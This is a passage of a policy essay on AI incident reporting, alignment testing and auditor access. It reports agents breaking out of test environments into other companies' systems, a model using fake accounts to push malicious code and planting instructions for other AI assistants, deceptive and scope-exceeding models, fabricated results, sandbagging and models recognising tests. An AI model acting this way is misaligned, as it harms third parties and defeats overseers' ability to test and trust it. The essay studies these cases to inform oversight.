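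Politicians and campaigners made several other demands after the breach. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. This demand got less attention but was the most practical, because a root-cause investigation can start late only if the transcripts and the model still exist. OpenAI says it has moved the affected versions of the research model to restricted storage, so in principle investigators could still run them.

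### Telling the victims

OpenAI has proposed that developers be legally required to notify affected parties. Ordinary data-breach laws generally require a company that has lost people's data to tell those people, but they don't cover a company whose software carried out the breach.

The duty would have changed little in July, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It might have mattered after 26 May, when agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed credentials to create repositories on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff noticed improper internet access at about that time. If they had been required to find out whom it affected, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in. A developer can easily satisfy a duty that begins only when it knows about a victim by not looking for victims, so developers also need a duty to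 monitor, which OpenAI has proposed as well.

Notifying the victim is mainly a matter of fairness, but it could also help researchers, because the victim has its own logs, which the developer does not control. Hugging Face published a forensic analysis of the attack, so outsiders could compare its record with OpenAI's.

These proposals were part of OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53, reported on 24 August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The legislature's session ended a week later. In late October, lawmakers were still questioning company executives about possible safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

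On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, with the Assembly's speaker as co-author. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", though he expects the bill's authors to fix some technical problems. AB 1 is not yet law, but Californians who want better incident reports can now ask their legislators about specific wording.

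### Near misses and the fear of reporting

The warnings in May, June and early July were near misses, and aviation has a long-established way of collecting reports of these. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report them to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. It gives up some penalties so that it can learn about problems before they kill anyone.

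AI developers could use something similar, but anonymity would be harder to provide because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report describing over a thousand agents in a hacking test would identify the company to anyone in the field. Combining reports from several companies would help, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but would also remove much of the detail that makes a report useful to researchers.

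A more serious objection is that reporting could discourage testing. The breach came to light because OpenAI was testing a dangerous ability under conditions that brought it out. A company that tests less will have fewer incidents to report and know less about its models. Arnold and Llerena see this risk wherever a duty applies only to what a risk assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Outside investigators face the same pressure. METR says it knew its report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction.

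The breach also provides some opposing evidence. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the California Assembly's paper. It published them within ten days. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, although Anthropic did not face a fine for what it found.

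That suggests separating reports from punishment. A state could promise not to fine a developer for an incident that it reports promptly, and penalize only those that conceal one. It could also set a minimum amount of testing, so that developers can't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. To speed up reporting, Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice at first and a full account once the developer has the problem under control. Less serious events could go into a periodic report. A small state office couldn't examine every near miss carefully, but a periodic count would at least show whether such events are becoming more common.

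### When only an employee can speak

Where the law doesn't require a report, the public depends on the company to publish or an employee to talk. Journalists also reveal some incidents, though they usually need a source. Mission Local mentions a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection from retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies if they reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created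 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

A researcher at OpenAI who noticed agents exchanging messages in May might not qualify for protection at all, because handling such risks was not part of the job. A security responder on 27 June probably had a better claim, but would have needed grounds to believe that some odd network traffic pointed to a catastrophe. Neither could easily have reported a violation of the incident rules, since the state reads those rules as not covering even the eventual break-in. The protection is therefore weakest where the reporting duty has gaps, which is where the public most needs it.

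California's general whistleblower law may cover part of this gap. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law, and breaking into another company's computers is normally a crime. But computer-crime laws usually require intent, and it isn't clear whose intent would count when no person told the agents to do it. A legislator could remove the doubt by protecting anyone working for a developer, including contractors, who reports in good faith that a model has acted without authorisation.

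### A trigger in one sentence

A better reporting duty would depend on facts that a security team can establish quickly, before anyone has worked out what the model was trying to do. For example:

> A frontier developer must notify the state within 72 hours of having reason to believe that a model it is training, testing or using has gained unauthorised access to, or control over, a computer system. This duty applies even if the model deceived no one and no harm followed.

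An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May would not count, because the agent gained nothing. The improper internet access that staff noticed in late May would count, so the state would have heard about it about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 27 June is a borderline case, because agents had already taken control of the shared service but the responders did not know it. The discovery on 5 July would clearly count, and the notice would have been due on 8 July, the day agents got out again.

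A notice would not have stopped them by itself. The state office had no power to halt the test and probably had nobody who could have interpreted the warning in time. A notice would more likely have helped inside the company, because to write one in May and another in July, someone senior would have had to ask what the agents were doing and whether it had happened before. OpenAI's leaders did not have that overview when the tests resumed on 7 July.

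Agents in training make an enormous number of attempts, and many will open something they shouldn't. Under this wording, the state will receive more notices than it can read unless it limits urgent notices to access outside the test environment or administrator-level control, and leaves the rest for a periodic count. The wording also misses misalignment that involves no break-in, such as a model falsifying its results. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, including fabricated results as well as escapes from sandboxes. For incidents without a break-in, researchers would learn more from regular figures on how often each kind of behaviour occurs, with a sample of transcripts, than from a notice about each case.

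## Alignment tests before release: the model OpenAI shelved

An incident report comes after a model has done something wrong. To act earlier, a government could require every model to pass safety tests before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on alignment tests. No law required this, but the decision gives some idea of how a mandate might work.

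### What OpenAI found and who decided

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are worse together, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps only if the agent reports having done so.

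OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests in more detail. Some check whether the model obeys restrictions, such as whether it respects warnings and leaves a honeypot (a planted temptation) alone while struggling with hard ExploitGym problems. Others look for deception in coding tasks or when the model's search tool is broken. These cover the two weaknesses Jain described, so OpenAI probably ran similar tests on GPT-6.1.

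Press accounts of GPT-6.1 indicate which way the test results went, but give no scores or pass mark. California's SB 53 requires a report only when a company releases a model. A developer therefore publishes a long document about a model that passes but can say almost nothing about one that fails, even though the failure is more useful to researchers. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so the cause of the failure may well be GPT-6.1's post-training. Comparing GPT-6.1 with a better-behaved version from the same base could help researchers find which part of training made it more deceptive.

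OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone. Under its Preparedness Framework, a board committee oversees its leaders' decisions about safeguards, but the framework's thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, not honesty. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the company credit for a choice that hurt it. The news broke the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson still thinks it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company, since a competitor that is further behind has even more reason to release a model that fails alignment tests.

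The standard may also have been low if the test was whether GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had attacked unrelated targets in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, so the failed tests delayed the release by less than seven weeks. This short delay weakens the argument that alignment tests would seriously harm a company that acted on them. But a developer that knows which two tests its model failed can keep training until the model passes them, and this can teach the model to pass without fixing the underlying problem. An outsider would need results for GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests, plus at least one test that the people training the models had never seen, to tell whether the problem had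 been fixed.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Most existing testing rules concern capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, concludes that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the level for models that can break into many well-defended systems. The Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models at that level, even during development. An alignment evaluation would instead test whether the model attacks a system that nobody told it to attack.

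The two kinds of test differ in how much they can prove. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, that proves it can, but staying within its limits in 100 tests is much weaker evidence that it always will. Even if the tests were realistic and independent, a model with no violations in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate of about 3%, which is a lot for a product that carries out millions of tasks.

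"Test models before release" could therefore mean several things, and the 2026 proposals differ accordingly. In June the White House set up a voluntary review alongside an executive order on AI innovation and security. Judging by its title, the order is mainly about security, which suggests tests of what attackers could do with a model. Either way, the review can't require an alignment test because it is voluntary.

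Companies sometimes decline voluntary tests. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first submitting it to AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI tested the model later and tested its successor before release, so Anthropic had not ended the arrangement. But AISI could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, when a bad result might have delayed it.

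OpenAI wants the federal government to require evaluations but not to have the power to block a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main federal body for frontier safety. Mandatory evaluation would close the gap that let Mythos 5.1 through. But if an evaluation found that a model deceived its users, the developer could still release it. The Senate negotiators' proposal to let the government block unsafe models goes further, but it would also do little for alignment if "unsafe" meant only that a model was good at hacking or biology.

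In OpenAI's September statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment", meaning a test that a model must pass before it moves to that stage. The gate is OpenAI's own rule rather than a proposal for legislation. The company introduced it for Astra and could drop it. Lehane asks Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation, which probably means that duties should grow with a model's abilities. Such regulation would allow alignment tests without necessarily requiring them. Lehane also wants the law to make developers monitor for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate effective safeguards. A constituent could reasonably ask OpenAI to support putting its own gate into the same law.

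### When a safety score measures ability

A safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may mostly measure a model's general ability. *Safetywashing*, published in 2024 by Ren, Basart and colleagues, tested for this. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked it. Many tracked it closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. A developer could therefore get a higher "safety" score by training a larger model and announce progress without having done any safety work, a practice the paper called safetywashing.

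Some benchmarks did better, such as those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where scores did not simply improve as models became more capable. The lesson for legislators is to prefer tests that a model can't pass just by knowing more.

Alignment tests have since moved in that direction. The tests in the GPT-6 Astra card score a model on what it does when given a task, so knowing the right answer to a moral question isn't enough. But a more capable model can still score higher because it is better at working out that it is being tested.

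### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes or suspects it is being tested. A made-up file, an implausible web page or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave can reveal a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists inconsistent data and tool responses among the clues.

An example with invented numbers shows why this weakens a mandate. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of tasks when it believes the task is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will see violations in only 0.4% of them. Customers' tasks look real, so the model will break its rules in 10% of those. A law that required a violation rate below 1% in evaluations would still allow this model's release.

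The 96% figure is real. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, and published the result with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The rest of the example is invented and may be too pessimistic. A model that considers that it might be in a test may not believe that it is, and may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic asks for this in its written guidance, which allows its models to say that they suspect a test but advises them to act as if the consequences may be real.

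So the effect of awareness matters more than how common it is, and the public knows less about the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test, and a judge scored how far this had shaped a choice the model made. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. AISI's figure is higher at least partly because it counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected its behavior. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

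### The AI Security Institute's study of Mythos 5

The most detailed public evidence on how awareness affects an alignment test comes from an accident. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

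In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (hiding malicious code in software that the real target uses). It submitted the code to a project run by a volunteer with no connection to the test, then created fake accounts to press for its approval. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants, but none of this caused harm.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer (the person in charge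 of the project) was real and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with simulated tools and no internet. Separately, they asked it directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it was carrying on with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Developers normally put such limits in the main instructions, where a model might give them more weight, rather than in a summary. Even so, lack of information doesn't explain the behaviour.

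Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in something like motivated reasoning. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task.

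Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not go on attacking after saying that an attack would do harm. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap, all from Anthropic. This gap means that a mandate cannot rely on the simplest kind of alignment test, which is to ask a model what it would do or whether something is wrong.

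The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a tempting route through an unrelated third party, and ran eight models on them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task, and the main reason it gave in its chain of thought when it didn't try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
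|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Two models scored zero, so both would have met a simple pass mark. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its score may only mean that it wasn't capable enough. OpenAI's next two models were more capable and attacked more often. This reverses the old safetywashing problem, because a less capable model gets the better safety score.

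Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for holding back, but its record of zero attacks is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it far more often. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may have recognised the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the good behaviour to better alignment. That seems right, because the models that behaved better also suspected a test more often.

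A different kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack when it otherwise wouldn't. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside the task it had been given, and in July Mythos 5 had excused its behaviour by claiming that a real person didn't exist. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

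### Should a law require tests that don't work well?

A company could reasonably object that mandatory alignment tests would depend on tools nobody has built. Reuel and colleagues found this problem with earlier rules. A mandatory test that models can recognise might also be worse than no test, because the public would trust the certificate.

This has happened in another industry. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during it. Researchers had found the problem by measuring cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, whereas a model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone designing it, but in both cases a required test can give regulators false assurance, as the emissions test did for years. The European Union afterwards required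 tests on real roads. Carmakers had to pass these to sell cars, so they had to pay for them.

A mandate could get better alignment tests funded in the same way. Developers now gain little commercially from a more rigorous test, since it will most likely reveal problems with their own product. If they could not release a model without credible evidence that it is aligned, they would have a reason to fund the people who produce that evidence. But a company will buy the cheapest test the law accepts, and a mandate that requires only "an alignment evaluation" will create a market for easy ones. The money therefore helps only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as credible.

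Money would not solve every problem. In July, AISI had allowed internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and that realism put strangers at risk. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access. Those limits were necessary, but they may make a test easier for a model to recognise. A country that made testing compulsory would need enough evaluators that one security incident didn't hold up every release.

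Meanwhile, even imperfect tests can justify holding a model back. GPT-6.1 did badly enough for OpenAI to shelve it, whatever it had inferred about its situation. A law could treat a failure as a reason to delay a release without treating a pass as proof of safety. Some failures would be false alarms, from models that correctly inferred that nothing was at stake. If GPT-6.2 is a guide, a false alarm would set a release back by several weeks, a delay worth accepting to catch a model like Mythos 5.

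### What a mandate should specify

A mandate should first require tests that resemble the model's real work. Evaluators can build these from records of actual use instead of inventing scenarios. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating how OpenAI staff use the company's coding agent, Codex. The evaluator should keep some scenarios secret from the developer and report how often the model suspected a test. If it often did, the evaluator should also estimate how this affected its behaviour, for example by making the signs of a test stronger or weaker and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The law could set these conditions and leave the choice of tests to a public body or to licensed auditors.

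The tests should come before internal deployment, because staff often give a model access to valuable systems long before customers can use it. OpenAI already accepts this in principle, since its *Managing frontier AI risk* treats alignment testing as part of internal deployment. There is a case for testing alignment even earlier, before capability tests. The Hugging Face breach and AISI's incident both happened during capability tests, when evaluators had switched off safeguards to see how well a model could hack. A contained alignment test beforehand would have given them some warning of what the model might do without those safeguards.

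Developers should also have to publish failures, including those of models they never release. A useful report on GPT-6.1 would give its scores on both tests beside those of GPT-6, the number of runs, a few transcripts, and OpenAI's best explanation for the failure. Companies will object, correctly, that publishing the scenarios helps the next model recognise them, since models train on internet text. The public version could therefore describe the scenarios in general terms, while outside researchers see the originals in confidence.

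Finally, the law must specify what happens after a failure. OpenAI's blueprint omits this, and it is the part a company under commercial pressure has most reason to avoid. A model that fails should stay at its current stage (the research sandbox or use by a small group of staff) until the developer has explained the failure and an outside evaluator has tested the corrected model on new scenarios. To pass, a model should stay below a fixed rate of violations over a stated number of runs. Requiring only an improvement on the previous model would be easier to agree on, but it would let a successor to Mythos 5 pass even if it attacked strangers in 59% of runs.

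## Model access for auditors: what experiments show about how much is needed

An outside evaluator can judge only what the developer lets them examine. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, its researchers read the agents' raw chains of thought. But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that METR could not query the main model involved. METR therefore could not rerun the task after telling the agents that nobody would check their methods, to see whether they still attacked.

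Auditors usually want deeper access than companies want to give. Since 2025, several groups have tested the benefits of deeper access by planting a fault in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs and reads the model's replies, as a customer does. A developer can also reveal the probabilities that the model calculates for every possible next word before it writes each one. These let the auditor tell a confident "no" from a "no" that was nearly a "yes".

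A still deeper level of access includes the activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as they process a text. Activations come in layers, from the input to the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access to such internals and "white-box" for full access, which includes the weights and the ability to train the model further. The paper also uses "outside-the-box" for access to information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

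These levels of access are not strictly cumulative. In August, for example, METR had much outside-the-box information but lacked black-box access to the main model. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system and lets an auditor test situations that have not come up yet.

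### The case against auditing from outside

Casper and colleagues think black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can test only the inputs they think of, so they can miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). They also can't tell from outside whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter the developer put around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well.

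Auditors with deeper access can use other methods. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. Training the model a little further can uncover abilities that it has but does not show. An auditor who has the training data can trace a fault to its source.

These arguments concern what an auditor could do with more access. To test whether auditors actually find more with that access, researchers need a model whose fault they already know.

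### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During reinforcement learning, developers often use a second model, the reward model, to score answers in place of people. The researchers generated documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include unnecessary decimal places. They trained a language model on these documents in a simulated extra stage of pre-training, then trained it to act on the quirks and hide that it was doing so. The resulting model aimed to score well with the reward model rather than to please the user.

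Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later repeated the process on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They left five quirks out of the later training, so the model had only read about them, but it still exploited them. That suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. One quirk was a very low score for any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, which made secrecy part of the objective.

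In the original game, four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues attribute the outcome to access, reporting that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

Quirks are easy to see in the model's outputs. An auditor may well notice, for example, that an explanation of photosynthesis ends with a film recommendation. The reason for a quirk is harder to find, because the model has been trained to conceal it. In the replication, a questioner asked why the model had stated a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the concealment training, the model's answer cited biases in reward models. Afterwards, the model answered that it found the format helpful. An automated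 questioner almost never got the final model to reveal the reason, even when the questioner already had that information. An auditor with the training data could instead search it for the quirk and find a document that explained it.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents replay the game. They found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. Even with these tools, an agent working alone succeeded in only 13% of runs, partly because it stuck to its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

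Training data may be less useful in real audits than it was in the game, because the researchers had put the explanation of the model's fault there. A real training set is unlikely to contain such an explanation, but training records can hold other evidence. For example, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found in its records that cheating had been rewarded.

### When deeper access did not help

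For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and succeeded if one of its ten guesses at the behaviour was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that needs no internal access. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. No tool that used the activations did as well. A tool that pushed the activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

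Training method also made a large difference. The models hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

AuditBench does not refute the earlier game's results. Its auditor was a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often misread its evidence. When one tool found internal signs of programming-contest formats in a model that faked solutions, the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the faking. None of the tools searched training data, which had been very useful in the game. Still, activations evidently don't help much if the auditor can't interpret them.

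The results also suggest that the type of black-box access matters. A chat product may not let auditors write the first words of the model's answer or have it continue plain text, though neither control reveals anything about the model's internals. In the original game, a similar plain-text method drew out information about the quirks in 11.4% of samples. Auditors should ask for these controls first, because the developer gives up little by providing them.

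Internal access did not guarantee success in other tests either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an AISI exercise in which auditors looking for models that hid their abilities misjudged most of them even with internal access, and did somewhat better when they could train the models. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026), AI agents predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The researchers established the right answers by editing the prompt and sampling the model again, which takes only queries. They caution that most of the behaviours tested were simpler than the ones auditors investigate.

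Blatant faults are easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues treat access as one of three resources that can limit an auditor, along with data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a small neural network that examines a model's responses and gives a verdict. They measured how well it did with every combination of the three resources, using the probe's size as a proxy for computing power.

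| Audit task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
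| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has most of what they need. The same is probably true of other rates, such as how often a model goes beyond its instructions in ordinary work.

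Access mattered far more when the developer was cheating. Here a simulated developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, as a lender might show an auditor its model's decision on another applicant. The researchers measured how likely the probe was to rate a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data added little.

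For lie detection, the researchers used the same scoring on conversations in which a language model answered simple factual questions and was sometimes told to deceive. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the score on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only about 0.06 with them. At 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

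Goyal and colleagues plot these results as level curves, which join combinations of resources that give equally good audits, much as contour lines on a map join places of equal height. On Mistral, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a score of 0.849, while 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities and no hidden layer gave 0.856, so the two points lie on almost the same curve. A developer that wanted to keep the layer private could therefore offer ten times as many transcripts, with word probabilities, without making the audit worse.

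The trade is much worse on the other models. The table gives scores for the largest probe.

| Model | 100 transcripts with one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities | Transcripts needed to replace the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 | About 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 | More than 3,000 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 | More than 3,000 |

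A law could not sensibly set one exchange rate for all models. The transcripts are also harder to supply than ordinary queries, because each reply must be labeled as a lie or not. The researchers had labels because they used a dataset in which others had already established what each model believed.

### Lies the auditor has not seen before

Those scores apply to the kind of lie each probe was trained on. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on that kind and only 0.67 on other kinds.

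More access sometimes made the result worse. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous science. The model was lying if it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On Llama, the probe scored 0.570 with word probabilities and 0.492 with every hidden layer. On Mistral, it fell from 0.558 to 0.471. With full access, the auditor did no better than guessing. Access helped with other lies, sometimes a lot. When Mistral falsely denied knowing an answer, the score rose from 0.405 with the reply text alone to 0.678 with full access.

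Extra training transcripts also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 when the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe fits too closely to the lies it was trained on. It may partly be detecting the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason.

For alignment, 0.67 is the more relevant score. An auditor of a frontier model is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of the model lying without being instructed to. A detector that does well on simple instructed lies could give false reassurance about other kinds of lies. An auditor who gets activations should therefore also get the developer's records of real misbehaviour to test the detector on.

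The exact figures should not go into a standard. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and none of the experiments gave the probe access to weights or training data. A better auditing method might also get more out of the same access.

### Why developers refuse, and what they could offer

Developers' reasons for refusing access include trade secrets, privacy and the risk that someone will copy the model. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to work out details of a model's design, extract training text and train other models to imitate it. Cen and Alur likewise observe that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system.

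The objection is strongest for weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so protecting them matters for safety as well as profit. The objection is much weaker for extra queries or control over how an answer begins, at least when the auditor is under contract.

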